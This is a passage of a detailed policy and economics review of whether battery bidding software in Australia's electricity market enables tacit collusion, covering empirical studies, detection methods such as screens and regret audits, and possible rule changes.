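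An industry report cited by AEMC staff counted 15 suppliers of automated bidding in the NEM in 2021. Some suppliers sell only software, while others also provide a trading desk or control the battery itself. The generating company AGL bids for its own batteries in-house.

How much control owners keep over their bidding software is disputed. The registered market participant remains responsible for the bids and can set limits on the software. Eschenbaum infers that owners rarely override individual bids because recalculating a whole day of interdependent bids is difficult, but this claim is not based on a count of overrides. AEMC staff heard anecdotally that some trading desks have one person on duty overnight, or nobody if an autobidder is running, although the market rules require someone to be available.

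### The AEMC's warning and Kelly's reply

In 2024, staff at the Australian Energy Market Commission argued that Australia's National Electricity Market is increasingly vulnerable to algorithmic collusion. They noted that the market operator publishes detailed network data and, for a fee, lets firms use an offline copy of the program that clears the market, so a seller can work out how a new strategy would change the results. They also argued that a learning program can easily test rivals' reactions, respond quickly when one of them undercuts, and commit its owner to a strategy that rivals may learn to predict.

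The staff illustrate the danger with a hypothetical market in which generators withhold 10% of the quantity in their seven lowest bands. A more expensive offer then sets the price, and all of them earn more on what they still sell. The staff worry most that no generator risks much by trying this. For example, a generator with 500 MW and a cost of $50 per MWh might withhold 10 MW when the price is $60. It earns $14,600 more per hour if its rivals do the same and the price rises to $90, and $100 less per hour if they don't and the price stays at $60.

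This explains why a program might find the strategy while exploring, but not why the strategy would last. At $90, a generator that returns its 10 MW to the market earns another $400 an hour as long as the price holds, so something has to deter it. If 10 MW were enough to move the price that far, a single generator would withhold it without help from rivals. The AEMC staff present collusion as a risk and offer no evidence that it has happened in the NEM.

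Declan Kelly replied in WattClarity's *Bidding algorithms* that tacit collusion in the NEM is a remote possibility. Kelly manages regulatory policy and corporate affairs at Flow Power, an energy company, and so is not a disinterested observer. The reply makes several points:

- Owners set their own constraints and strategies, even when software does most of the work.
- Batteries have different objectives. Some help a retailer cover its customers' demand, some operate under long-term contracts, and others provide network services.
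- If most batteries followed one strategy, an owner could profit by choosing another.
- Software suppliers would break the law for, at best, marginal gains to their customers.
- The NEM is complex and has many participants, unlike the markets in which collusion has appeared.

Kelly also objects that the AEMC's examples are nothing like the NEM. In one, two Amazon booksellers' pricing formulas reacted to each other until a biology textbook was priced at 23 million US dollars.

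Different objectives probably make it harder for independent programs to settle on a common strategy. They are less of an obstacle when the programs share a supplier, which can apply one forecast to every customer's settings. There are also fewer participants than there appear to be, because each region of the NEM has only about a dozen large batteries. The profit from abandoning a shared strategy makes tacit collusion difficult but not impossible.

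The reply is more persuasive about the software's benefits. A large battery earned about $150,000 per MW in 2024, and without an autobidder its owner would need a large trading team to compete. Kelly argues that cheap bidding software lets new firms enter and weakens the dominance of the old generating companies. The AER also found that new batteries had reduced concentration at peak times and helped lower evening prices in 2025. Kelly does not dismiss all concerns about shared software. WattClarity's earlier post *Hot chips, algorithms and electricity markets* describes how competitors in the sugar and rental markets gave information to a common platform that told them what to charge.

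### Which software bids for which battery

Eschenbaum tested whether batteries bid differently when they share a software provider. The study covers 52 batteries in four regions of Australia's National Electricity Market from April 2025 to February 2026, with one observation per battery every five minutes. The market operator doesn't record which software a battery uses, so Eschenbaum searched company filings, product pages and owners' statements, and linked 42 of the batteries to 11 providers.

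| Region | Batteries with a known provider | Largest provider | Its share of their capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | 11 | Fluence | 63% |
| Queensland | 10 | Tesla | 59% |
| Victoria | 12 | Tesla | 57% |
| South Australia | 9 | AGL (in-house) | 29% |

Eschenbaum inferred some of these links and rates seven of the 14 to Tesla as only probable, typically because the battery uses Tesla hardware, which Tesla usually sells with its bidding software. The study also can't detect when an owner changed providers. Such errors would normally make batteries that share software look more like those that don't, so they are more likely to hide an effect than to create one.

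### Batteries that bid alike

On 1 July 2025 the operator began publishing the total energy stored in each region's batteries, along with each battery's level on the previous trading day. Until then, rivals had to estimate these amounts from past charging and discharging. Eschenbaum compared pairs of batteries before and after the change. The table gives the average correlation between paired batteries within a day, first for which of the ten bands they offered their power in and then for when they changed their energy bids.

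| Pair of batteries | Position of offers, before and after | Timing of rebids, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Same provider, same region | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.22, 0.35 |
| Same provider, different regions | 0.22, 0.18 | 0.20, 0.25 |
| Different providers, same region | 0.27, 0.23 | 0.04, 0.04 |
| Different providers and regions | 0.22, 0.18 | 0.05, 0.04 |

The software clearly affects when batteries rebid. Two batteries with the same provider tend to rebid at the same moments even when they are in different states, while neighbouring batteries with different providers hardly ever do. The evidence that the software affects the position of offers is weaker. Offers from batteries with the same provider and region became more alike only relative to those of other pairs, which drifted apart. The data also cover only three months before the reform, all in autumn and early winter, so a seasonal change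 could explain some of the difference.

Publishing the data seems to have helped batteries bid more efficiently. Eschenbaum tested changes to a sample of their energy bids and estimated what each change would have earned. A battery had missed at least one improvement worth more than $1 in 21.7% of the sampled intervals before the reform and 8.8% after it.

A shared forecast is enough to make batteries bid alike without colluding, but this can still cost consumers money. Suppose a region uses 8,000 MWh in a quiet hour at $80 per MWh and 10,000 MWh in a busy hour at $120. If a shared forecast makes the batteries' responses stronger, so that the prices become $70 and $130, the average of the two prices is unchanged. But consumers pay $20,000 more because they buy more in the expensive hour. Eschenbaum derives the same effect in a formal model, where it grows as fewer providers control more of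 the capacity.

### Testing whose profit the bids serve

To find out whether the software also protects its other customers' profits, Eschenbaum first estimated what stored energy was worth to each battery, working backwards from 10 p.m. through the possible prices and levels of charge. Between 3 p.m. and 10 p.m., a megawatt-hour was typically worth about $150 when the battery and its region's fleet were low on charge, and $38 when both were well charged. A $100 offer may therefore be a way to withhold power or just to save it for later.

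Eschenbaum then altered real bids from between 4 p.m. and 10 p.m. Each alteration lowered the price of capacity that a battery had offered just above the clearing price, so that it would sell. An open-source copy of the operator's program cleared the auction again with everyone else's bids unchanged. On the original bids, the copy matched the official price to within five cents in half of the cases. Each rerun produced a new price and a new profit for every battery, with profit including the change in the value of the energy it had left. The final sample contains about 49,000 alterations.

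Suppose battery A could have earned $30 more by selling more power, but the lower price would have cost battery B $50. B has a different owner but the same software provider. The conduct parameter, λ, is the weight that a battery's bids give to the profits of other owners' batteries with the same provider, relative to its own profit. If λ were 0, the bids would serve only A's owner, and A would have sold more. If λ were 1, both batteries' profits would count equally, and A would have held back because together they would have lost $20. Any λ of at least 0.6 explains why A held back, because 0.6 × $50 = $30.

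In another auction, A could again have earned $30 more, but B would have lost only $20, so a gain of $10 remains unexplained even when λ is 1. Eschenbaum squares the unexplained gains, sums them and chooses the λ between 0 and 1 that gives the smallest total. For these two auctions, the total is 30² + 30², or 1,800, when λ is 0, and 10², or 100, when λ is 1. The estimate would be 1, and counting B's profit would explain 94% of the squared gains that A passed up.

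The results from the real data are much less clear. The table shows the estimated λ and the percentage of restraint it explains, measured in the same way. The first column is the provider's share of the battery capacity that owners had offered within one price band of the clearing price.

| Provider's share | Tesla: λ | Tesla: restraint explained | Fluence: λ | Fluence: restraint explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
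| 20–30% | 1.00 | 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| 30–40% | 1.00 | 25.2% | 0.74 | 6.5% |
| 40–50% | 1.00 | 27.8% | 1.00 | 18.0% |
| 50–60% | 1.00 | 13.8% | 1.00 | 12.0% |
| 60–70% | 1.00 | 20.1% | 1.00 | 10.6% |
| 70–80% | 0.31 | 9.2% | 0.00 | under 0.1% |

Between roughly 30% and 70%, a λ near 1 fits the bids noticeably better than a λ of 0. Below 30%, the two values fit almost equally well, although Eschenbaum had enough data to detect a difference as large as the one between 30% and 70%. Above 70%, one owner usually held most of the provider's capacity, which left too few cases to test. In the auctions that support the finding, the provider's capacity near the clearing price belonged to 2.2 firms on average.

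The estimate of λ = 1 for Tesla is weak evidence that Tesla gives weight to other owners' profits. Every alteration adds supply, so the other batteries nearly always lose, and a higher weight on their profits nearly always explains more restraint. When Eschenbaum randomly shuffled the losses among the alterations for each provider, λ for Tesla still came out at 1 in most of the shuffles. The improvement in fit is better evidence, but it is modest. Even in the best case, counting other owners' profits leaves more than 70% of the restraint unexplained.

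### The placebo test and other explanations

Any battery that is selling power loses when the price falls, so almost any group of batteries might appear to explain some of the restraint. Eschenbaum therefore swapped each provider's batteries for nearby ones that had different providers and owners, matching the groups on number and capacity, and repeated this 500 times. For Tesla, the real group explained 19.6% of the restraint and the substitutes explained 13.2% on average. For Fluence, the figures were 9.7% and 2.1%. None of the 500 substitute groups for either provider explained as much of the restraint as the real group.

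This is the study's strongest evidence that the software matters, though it also suggests that two-thirds of the apparent effect for Tesla does not come from sharing a provider. Groups matched on capacity may also have had different amounts to lose from a lower price, because a battery loses only on the power it is selling at that moment, and batteries with the same software tend to sell at the same moments.

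Eschenbaum also considered whether the owners could have known that selling more would be profitable. The effect is concentrated in bids that the software submitted within 15 minutes of the auction, when forecasts are accurate, and disappears in bids submitted more than an hour ahead. If the owners could have seen the missed profits only in hindsight, the effect should be stronger in the earlier bids.

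Unmeasured costs are harder to rule out. Eschenbaum calculated how large such a cost would have to be, per MWh, to explain the restraint as well as λ does. In two of the eight groups of results, no finite cost would be enough. In the other six, the required cost ranges from $8 to $59. The $8 figure is for Fluence at shares of 30–40%, the group that supplies about 60% of the relevant Fluence data. The model appears to allow only about $1 per MWh for wear, so an owner who valued wear and warranty limits at $10 per MWh would seem to be holding back for the benefit of others. Such a cost alone would not explain why the real groups did better than the substitutes.

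The list of owners shows Eku Energy as a participant in both Hazelwood and Rangebank, two Fluence batteries in Victoria, and Akaysha for both Fluence batteries in Queensland. The test needs at least two owners per provider in a region, yet the sample includes Fluence batteries in Queensland. If the study counted linked owners as rivals, common ownership would explain some of the restraint.

### What the restraint costs

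In the auctions that support the finding, the most profitable change a single owner could have made would have lowered the regional price by a median of $1.28 per MWh and a mean of $2.70. In a region that uses 8,000 MW, an extra $1.28 per MWh adds about $850 to the cost of five minutes of electricity. Scaling up from the sample, Eschenbaum estimates the cost to consumers at about $5.5 million a year, of which $3.1 million relates to Tesla's software and $2.4 million to Fluence's.

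Eschenbaum describes this as a local estimate that changes one battery's bids while holding all others fixed, so it doesn't predict what prices would be if every battery served only its owner. It also covers only three sizes of alteration, the range of shares in which the test found an effect, and the current fleet. It leaves out six days of sustained extreme prices because they would have dominated the results. Eschenbaum considers the total conservative and expects it to grow as more batteries connect. But another omission could make the total too high. Energy that a battery sells at six o'clock is no longer available at eight, and the calculation counts the lower price at six without the higher price that may follow.

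The batteries themselves have very little money at stake. In the sampled auctions where counting other owners' profits reverses the decision, batteries gave up about $28,600 over ten months, and others with the same provider kept $54,200. At the average earnings Kelly reports, the Tesla and Fluence fleets would take in well over $600 million a year. A deliberate scheme to raise customers' joint profits seems unlikely for so little money. An unintended side effect of how suppliers design or tune their programs seems more plausible.

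That explanation doesn't require any program to learn how a rival reacts. Batteries A and B have different owners, but the same company's software writes the bids for both, so the two bidders are not independent learners. Eschenbaum's result is evidence about rivals that share a provider. It doesn't show whether separately developed programs tacitly collude.

### Batteries that belong to larger portfolios

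Owners can also have their own reasons to hold a battery back. The AER compared seven large batteries in New South Wales in 2025. Two had owners with no other power plants in the NEM, and five had owners whose batteries made up less than a quarter of their capacity. When supply was tightest, the first two offered 60% of their capacity below the clearing price, while the other five offered 35%. The AER saw a similar difference in Victoria, but a less clear one in Queensland and South Australia.

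Suppose a company has 1,000 MW of coal plants running and a 100 MW battery. The price is $130 per MWh, and the battery's energy would be worth $100 per MWh later. If holding the battery back for an hour raises the price by $5, the company gives up $3,000 on the battery and earns $5,000 more from coal. An owner with only the battery would lose the $3,000 and gain nothing. This is unilateral market power, and it doesn't depend on what software the company's rivals use.

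The AER also gives an innocent explanation, that a company may keep its battery in reserve in case one of its other plants fails while it has customers to supply at a fixed price. With only seven batteries, the comparison can't separate the two motives, and the two standalone batteries may differ from the rest in other ways.

Portfolios also complicate the conduct test, because it measures an owner's profit only from its batteries in the region. The test leaves out income from coal, gas or wind, so a company that protects such income would seem to miss profitable sales. Eschenbaum responds that the substitute batteries in the placebo test should explain this kind of restraint as well as the real group does, and they don't. This response is reasonable as long as matching on capacity is close enough.

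The AER found no sustained market power across the NEM as a whole. It judged that most bidding reflected market conditions, but suspects that some companies' behaviour involves market power. It warned that a shared AI product might treat its customers' combined capacity as one block, which is close to what Eschenbaum reports. The regulator published guidance on automated bidding in August 2026. It also describes monitoring as a significant challenge, with 73 million rebids in 2025.

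### Petrol stations and apartments

Two studies outside electricity could compare sellers before and after they began using software. Eschenbaum could not do this because autobidders were already widespread in the NEM when the data began.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic pricing and competition*, studied German petrol stations. They had no record of which stations used pricing software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in things like how often a station changed its price and how fast it reacted to rivals. In places with two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. According to AEMC staff, the increase in the 2020 version of the study was 9% on average and 29% in local duopolies.

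Stations gained only when both adopted the software, which suggests that the programs changed how they competed, and tacit collusion is a natural explanation. If the software had only helped a station judge its customers better, a station that adopted alone should have gained too. But the prices don't show which supplier each station used, and two stations with the same supplier might have raised their prices together because of shared code, as the NEM batteries may have done.

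Petrol retailers can also keep prices high without software. AEMC staff recount a study by Byrne and de Roos (2019) of petrol retailers in Perth, where BP led price increases and its rivals learned to follow. Tacit collusion raised margins there by up to 57% between 2010 and 2015. The German study's comparison over time is essential because high margins alone would not show that software caused them.

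Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, collected data on which US apartment buildings had adopted rent-setting software. Much like Eschenbaum, they tested whether the rents made sense if each building maximised its own profit, or only if it also counted the profits of other buildings with the same software. They estimated how renters respond to prices and worked out what the buildings' costs would have to be under each assumption. According to Eschenbaum's summary, the common algorithm took competitors' profits into account. Calder-Wang and Kim also distinguish this from responsive pricing, in which software merely follows market conditions more closely.

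| | Petrol stations | Apartments | Batteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Assad and colleagues | Calder-Wang and Kim | Eschenbaum |
| Evidence of who used software | Changes in pricing patterns | Hand-collected records | Public records, with some inference |
| Before-and-after comparison | Yes | Yes | No |
| Main test | Margins when one or both rivals adopt | Own profit against joint profit | Own profit against joint profit |
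| Did the rivals share a provider? | Unknown | Yes | Yes |

The rental study makes Eschenbaum's result more believable because it reached a similar conclusion with a different method in a very different market. Both studies concern a common supplier. The petrol study is the most relevant to independent learners, but petrol stations, like the simulated shops, don't sell through auctions.

### Independent learners in power auctions

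No field study has yet identified collusion among independent learners in a power auction. Eschenbaum, whose study appeared in August 2026, knew of no earlier field evidence on bidding algorithms of any kind. The conduct test could in principle measure how much weight a battery's bids give to rivals that use other providers. The substitute groups explained 13% of the restraint for Tesla, but that figure can't serve as such a measure, because any group of batteries that loses from a lower price will explain some of the restraint.

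The lack of evidence of collusion is only mildly reassuring, since researchers have barely begun to look for it. There may also be few independent learners in use. Fluence's Mosaic bidding software may not learn how rivals respond to its bids, and suppliers rarely publish enough about their programs for an outsider to tell.

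## Telling collusion from ordinary market power

A regulator that suspects two autobidders of tacit collusion can start with their bids, which the market operator already records, or with their software, which the regulator has to demand from the owners or suppliers. High prices alone don't prove collusion, since a pivotal seller can charge them without coordinating with rivals. The regulator needs evidence that sellers are giving up immediate profit because of how their rivals would respond in later auctions.

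### Screening prices and bids

Competition authorities find many cartels through leniency programmes, which offer lighter penalties to members who confess. Competition Policy International argues that these programmes probably attract members of cartels that are close to breaking up anyway, which is one reason authorities have turned to screens. A screen is a statistical test that searches prices, costs, market shares or bids for patterns that would be very unlikely under competition. Screens matter even more for bidding software, because if programs learn by themselves to keep prices high, nobody has anything to confess.

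Brown, Eckert and Silveira's review, *Screening for Collusion in Wholesale Electricity Markets*, gives three reasons to screen power markets in particular. Sellers interact often, they can observe a lot about each other, and they meet in several markets at once. A firm that loses sales to a rival in the energy market could retaliate in the reserve market.

The simplest screen is the margin between price and cost. Twomey, Green and colleagues survey measures of this general kind in *A Review of the Monitoring of Market Power*, but as ways to find market power, not collusion. The margin alone can't identify its cause. In the earlier example of two 60 MW stations with a cost of $20 per MWh, the margin is $80 in a one-shot equilibrium at the price cap, even without collusion.

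Unusually stable prices are another warning sign, because colluding sellers may prefer to leave a price alone when costs change, but prices can also be stable without collusion. In that example, the price stays at the cap for any demand between 60 and 120 MW, though no one is colluding. The NEM's rules also add some stability, since sellers can't change their ten prices during the day. And collusion can make prices less stable, as in the price wars that Fabra and Toro describe in Spain.

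A sudden change in bids can be more informative if the regulator knows its likely cause. In *Relational Collusion in the Colombian Electricity Market*, Bernasconi, Espinosa and colleagues studied a reform that might have made collusion harder to sustain. Some firms' bids collapsed as soon as the government announced the reform, before it took effect. A firm that only maximises its current profit has no reason to respond to a rule that doesn't yet apply, but a colluding firm might, because collusion depends on what sellers expect to happen later.

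This clever test is less reliable where sellers store water or energy. If sellers expect the reform to lower future prices, stored water is worth less today, and a competitive hydropower plant would cut its offers too. The test would also miss collusion among most learning programs. A Q-learner doesn't take government announcements as input, so it would change its bids only after the reform had changed its profits.

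### Two batteries and one heat forecast

Correlated bids are probably the most tempting evidence of collusion, but in electricity auctions the weather can also make bids move together. *Hypothesis Testing Approach to Detecting Collusion in Competitive Environments* (2020) cites studies that found bids were more correlated than usual in auctions with known collusion.

Suppose two batteries have different owners and different software. At 3 p.m., each owner's software sets an asking price for energy that the battery could instead hold until 7 p.m. Both programs use the official temperature forecast to predict the 7 p.m. price, then adjust the result for the owner's circumstances, such as battery wear or a contract.

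| Forecast temperature (°C) | Predicted 7 p.m. price ($/MWh) | Battery A's offer | Battery B's offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 80 | 85 | 85 |
| 31 | 110 | 105 | 115 |
| 34 | 140 | 145 | 135 |
| 37 | 170 | 165 | 165 |
| 40 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

The correlation between the two sets of offers is 0.99, although neither battery bases its offers on the other's. If the regulator subtracts the predicted price from each offer, only the private adjustments remain, and their correlation is zero.

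That correction works only if the regulator knows which forecast the battery owners used. Suppose both owners had bought a better forecast, which put the price on the hottest day at 200 when the official forecast implied 170. The regulator would subtract 170, and the correlation of what was left would be 0.88, so the batteries would look coordinated just because their owners had the same private forecast.

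Colluding sellers' bids can also move in opposite directions. In Fabra's rotation scheme, one firm bids high whenever the other bids low, so a regulator looking for a positive correlation would find a negative one.

### Machine learning on two Italian cases

Combining many screens might work better than using one. Proz and Huber (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detecting Collusion and Capacity Withholding in Wholesale Electricity Markets*, trained a classifier on two Italian cases. In both, plants that failed to sell in the day-ahead auction could earn more in the balancing market, where the grid operator had few alternatives and paid each plant the price it had offered.

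In Campania in 2010, three owners with four generating units deliberately priced themselves out of the day-ahead auction on Sundays and holidays. They then took turns supplying the balancing market at about two and a half times the day-ahead price. The authorities found out through an anonymous tip. In Brindisi in 2016, the largest owner began withholding power alone, and a second owner later joined. Balancing costs there were €320 million higher than in the previous year.

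The classifier uses features of the balancing offers, such as their variance and the gap between the two lowest. Brown, Eckert and Silveira had pointed out that existing methods ignored withholding in one market to raise prices in another. Proz and Huber therefore added four measures from the day-ahead auction, including the number of offers and the total quantity offered. With data from only the four suspected units in the balancing market, the day-ahead measures raised accuracy from 61% to 79% for Campania and from 90% to 96% for Brindisi. When the data included every seller in the zone, accuracy was at least 98% with the balancing measures alone.

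These figures probably overstate how well the classifier would do in a new case. Proz and Huber randomly split the hours of each case into a training set and a test set, so the classifier was tested on an episode it had already learned from. All the hours they labelled competitive also came from later in the same year, so it may partly have learned to tell spring and summer from autumn and winter. They warn about overfitting because they had only two cases.

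The labels are a deeper problem because they may not identify collusion. The Italian authority did not charge the Brindisi owners with collusion, and one of them had started withholding alone. A classifier trained on those hours learns to detect withholding, whether or not rivals coordinated it.

Half of the hours in the data were collusive, which also makes the task easier than a regulator's. One region of the NEM has 105,120 auctions a year. If sellers colluded in one auction in a thousand, a screen that was right 98% of the time would flag about 103 collusive auctions and 2,100 competitive ones, so about 95% of its alarms would be false. Screens can still help a regulator decide where to look.

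### Experiments on the software

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou could force a generator to deviate and watch its rivals because they controlled the whole simulated market. A regulator could run a similar test by ordering a power station to cut its offers at random times. Suppose the rivals' average offer normally varies from hour to hour with a standard deviation of $40 per MWh, and they punish a price cut by lowering that average by $5. To have an 80% chance of detecting the punishment at the 5% significance level, the regulator would need about 1,000 forced price cuts and 1,000 undisturbed hours for comparison. In a simulator, where demand and weather can stay fixed, one cut might be enough. Rivals that learn would also change their behavior over several hundred cuts, so the regulator would no longer be testing the behavior it set out to test.

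Inspecting what information a program uses takes less work. The economist Joseph Harrington suggested that in a market as simple as Calvano and colleagues' simulation, a rule could prohibit programs from basing their prices on a rival's past prices. Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, tested this idea with two Q-learners, each of which could observe only its own last price. Prices still ended up closer to the monopoly level than to the Nash level.

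When Courthoud forced one program to undercut, its rival did not react. The program had learned to punish itself, so it cut its own price further and lost money before returning to the high price. By that stage of training, it almost never explored twice in a row, so it never learned that repeated undercutting would have been profitable. Courthoud counts this as collusion because it involves reward and punishment, but it seems closer to a learning mistake, since the rival posed no threat. Banning the programs from using rivals' prices did not lower prices.

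Courthoud's test for collusion is to retrain one program, letting it explore again while its rival's strategy stays frozen. The retrained program found a more profitable strategy when the two had been keeping prices high, but not when the rival always charged the Nash price.

But this test is best at detecting high prices that result from mistakes, and it can miss collusion that works well. If a program's strategy is already the best reply to its rival's, including the rival's threats, retraining can't improve it. That was true of both programs in about half of Calvano and colleagues' sessions. Retraining also couldn't improve the strategy of a pivotal seller that had made full use of its market power, so a regulator couldn't use this result to distinguish collusion from ordinary market power.

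The test is also impractical in a live market, as Courthoud acknowledges, because the firm would lose money while its program explored and every other program would have to stop learning until the test was over. Courthoud therefore tried using the experiments that a program had already made in normal operation. For each situation and price, the method takes the most recent profit and the situation that followed, and calculates the best strategy from those records. The recalculated strategy was more competitive when the programs had been colluding, and unchanged when the rival had charged the Nash price. But in Calvano and colleagues' original setting, it didn't earn significantly more than the strategy it replaced, probably because it fitted the old data too closely. A program that has stopped exploring would supply few recent experiments, and in a power market, older experiments may reflect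 different weather and fuel prices.

### Mapping how programs respond

A regulator could also test what a program would do in each situation without intervening in the market. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, propose freezing two pricing programs and drawing an arrow from every pair of prices to the pair the programs would choose next. If both programs always compete, every arrow leads straight to the competitive prices. If they punish undercutting only temporarily, many arrows lead first to a punishment state and then back to the high price.

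The regulator can look for this bottleneck without knowing costs, demand, or even which prices are high. Among 1,800 pairs of Q-learners, the correlation between bottleneck size and profit gain was 0.67. The method misses permanent punishment, because prices then never return to the collusive level and most of the map leads to competition. Eschenbaum and Meylahn offer it as a screen, since a bottleneck can arise without collusion. In a power market, an empty battery would create one because it has to recharge before it can sell again, whatever happened earlier.

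The map also grows quickly as sellers are added. With 15 prices and a memory of one auction, two sellers have 225 possible situations and five have 759,375, before counting weather or stored energy. A program that is still learning may also later behave differently from the version the regulator froze.

Reading the code does not avoid any of these difficulties. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) object that it requires expensive experts, could expose trade secrets, and reveals little about how a neural network behaves. They are also sceptical of tests on artificial inputs, because a firm could design its program to behave well only during the test, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions.

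### Auditing for regret

Hartline and colleagues propose to examine what a seller actually did. Their measure, calibrated regret, is another name for swap regret: how much more the seller could have earned by replacing each price it used with another price every time it used it, while its rivals' prices stayed the same. Averaged over T auctions, it is

R = Σₚ max over q of (1/T) Σₜ πₜ(p) [(q − c) xₜ(q) − (p − c) xₜ(p)].

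Here p is a price the seller used, q is a possible replacement, and c is the seller's marginal cost. In auction t, the seller's program chose p with probability πₜ(p), and the seller would have sold the quantity xₜ(p) at that price.

Measuring regret separates two cases that a margin screen can't. If two 100 MW stations share the market at the $100 cap, each earns $4,000 but could have earned $7,900 by offering at $99, so each has a regret of $3,900 per auction. If each station has only 60 MW and one bids at the cap while the other bids at cost, neither could have earned more with a different offer, so both have zero regret, even though buyers pay the same price as in the first case.

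Regret is hard to estimate because the log shows sales only at the price the seller charged. Suppose one of the 100 MW stations offers at $100 with probability 0.9 and at $99 with probability 0.1, while its rival stays at $100. In ten typical auctions, it offers at $99 once and sells 100 MWh. To estimate sales at $99, the regulator divides that 100 MWh by 0.1, which gives 1,000, and counts zero for the other nine auctions. The average over the ten auctions is 100 MWh, which is correct. The same calculation for $100 gives 50 MWh. Offering at $99 instead of $100 would have added $3,900 of profit in 90% of auctions, so the estimated regret is $3,510 per auction.

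In the 2024 version, a seller had to give every possible price some chance of being chosen in every auction, or the regulator couldn't estimate what the seller would have earned at each price. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops this requirement and counts missing data against the seller. If a seller never tries a price, the regulator assumes it would have sold as much as at the next lower price it did try, or the maximum possible quantity if it tried no lower price.

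Both versions need a great deal of data. The number of auctions that guarantees a reliable result is

T = 2 ln(2k² / α) × (k p̄ / r)² × (1/π + 1)²,

where k is the number of prices, p̄ the highest price, r the regret that the regulator tolerates, α the accepted chance of error and π the smallest probability with which the seller uses a price. Take ten prices, a 5% chance of error, a minimum probability of 5%, and a tolerance of 5% of the profit from selling everything at the highest price at no cost. The formula then requires 293 million auctions, or about 2,800 years at the NEM's pace. The regulator also adds a margin of error to the estimate before deciding, so even a seller with no regret at all couldn't pass for about 700 years. The formula is a worst-case guarantee, and Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits online markets with very frequent sales better.

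### What a passed audit proves

A pass means that, for at least one cost the regulator considers plausible, the seller's offers over the audited period were close to the most profitable ones given what its rivals did. It covers only that period, and the same program might collude next month. A seller can also pass when the price is high. For example, the two 60 MW stations could take turns as the high bidder and hold the price at $100 forever. Both would pass, although the same market has a one-shot equilibrium with an average price of $84.

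Estimated regret depends heavily on which costs the regulator considers plausible. For the two 100 MW stations, it falls to zero if the regulator accepts a cost of $98 instead of $20. Hartline and colleagues found the same weakness in a simulation where two Q-learners settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable equilibrium. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1 but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3, so a regulator who accepted the higher cost and used a threshold of 0.006 would have passed the seller.

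Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' result on high prices without threats seems to be a more serious challenge to a regret audit, because one of the sellers has no regret of any kind. In the earlier example, learner A would pass the audit, but its rival B would fail because it earns only 22.50 a round and could have earned 98 by always undercutting A's price of 99. Hartline and colleagues make this argument and add that the two sellers can't both have vanishing regret while prices stay above the one-shot equilibrium. The argument is convincing only if the regulator audits every seller, including those that use a simple formula and no learning software.

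The kind of regret the regulator measures also matters. Comparing what the seller earned only with what the best single price would have earned isn't enough. Hartline, Long and Zhang give an example in which a seller charges 0.30 to customers it knows won't pay much and 0.66, the same as its rival, to everyone else. No single price would have earned it more, but keeping the 0.30 price and replacing 0.66 with 0.60 would have.

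A failed audit doesn't prove collusion either, because a program that optimises badly also has regret. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) found that learning programs sometimes reach high prices even in markets where collusion is impossible by design. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* cites an argument by Hartline that some such outcomes are better described as non-competitive behaviour by a single seller. Hartline and colleagues would fail these sellers anyway, since good algorithms are easy to obtain and a firm has no legitimate reason to use a bad one. That is a reasonable basis for a rule about software, but such a rule doesn't distinguish collusion from incompetence.

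### Where power auctions help and where they don't

| Method | What helps | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Screens | The operator records every bid | Weather and line limits move many bids at once |
| Forced deviation | The clearing program gives the immediate effect on prices and sales | Later reactions mix with changes in wind and demand |
| Retraining and strategy maps | A simulator can use the real market rules | Stored energy and network limits multiply the situations |
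| Regret audit | Re-running the auction replaces most of the estimation | The cost of stored energy depends on later prices |

Regret audits are much easier in a power auction than in a shop, where nobody knows how much a seller would have sold at another price. The regulator can change one seller's offer, keep all the others and clear the market again, as Eschenbaum did for the conduct test on Australian batteries. The regulator can therefore use a single auction to find the result of any alternative offer, whether or not the seller ever tried it, and the 2,800-year figure no longer applies. Hartline and colleagues describe an earlier test for procurement auctions, by Chassang and co-authors, that also uses the auction rules and everyone's bids. That test lets costs differ from one auction to the next, whereas Hartline and colleagues' own audit assumes a fixed cost.

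Re-running the auction doesn't show an auditor the bidder's cost, though, and a battery's cost depends on later prices, which collusion may have raised. Suppose two batteries collude to keep the 7 p.m. price at $300 instead of $150. At 5 p.m. each can truthfully say that its energy will be worth $300 later, so it refuses to sell for $200. An auditor who accepts $300 as the cost finds no regret at 5 p.m., even though collusion has raised the price at both times. The auditor would have to examine the 7 p.m. offers first, or treat the whole evening as one decision and carry the stored energy from each auction to the next. The same calculation is much longer for a hydropower reservoir, which can hold water for months.

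### Monitoring in Australia

Some of this work has begun in the NEM. Energy Consumers Australia is giving the University of New South Wales $185,000 to develop methods for studying bidding strategies and detecting patterns such as tacit or algorithmic collusion (*Open market monitoring project*, 2026). The university will also build open-source monitoring tools that anyone can use online. Outsiders could use these tools to check a regulator's conclusions. But a firm could also use them to train its bidding program to avoid being flagged, and the program might then learn a form of collusion that the tools don't detect.

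AEMC staff recommended a working group with the energy regulator and the competition authority to decide how to respond to the risk of collusion. They doubt that waiting for collusion to appear is acceptable, but warn that the volume of bids and rebids may make detecting it prohibitively expensive. Sampling, as in Eschenbaum's conduct test, could reduce that cost considerably.

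## Auction and market rules that make collusion harder

In a July 2024 paper on algorithmic collusion, AEMC staff say that waiting for collusion to appear is not acceptable, that detecting it may cost too much, and that banning AI or pricing algorithms would lose their benefits. McArdle (2025), in *AEMC releases July 2024 working paper 'Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion'*, dates the paper's publication to 4 September 2025. By then the market operator had begun publishing how much energy batteries held, although the staff had advised against releasing information that reveals a competitor's ability to store.

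Changing the market's rules could avoid part of the dilemma, because a rule that makes collusion unprofitable works even if nobody detects the collusion. The staff's list of options includes codes of conduct, reports on how firms use algorithms, limits on bidding, publishing less information, changes to competition law and easier market entry. The staff consider policies that promote competition the most effective.

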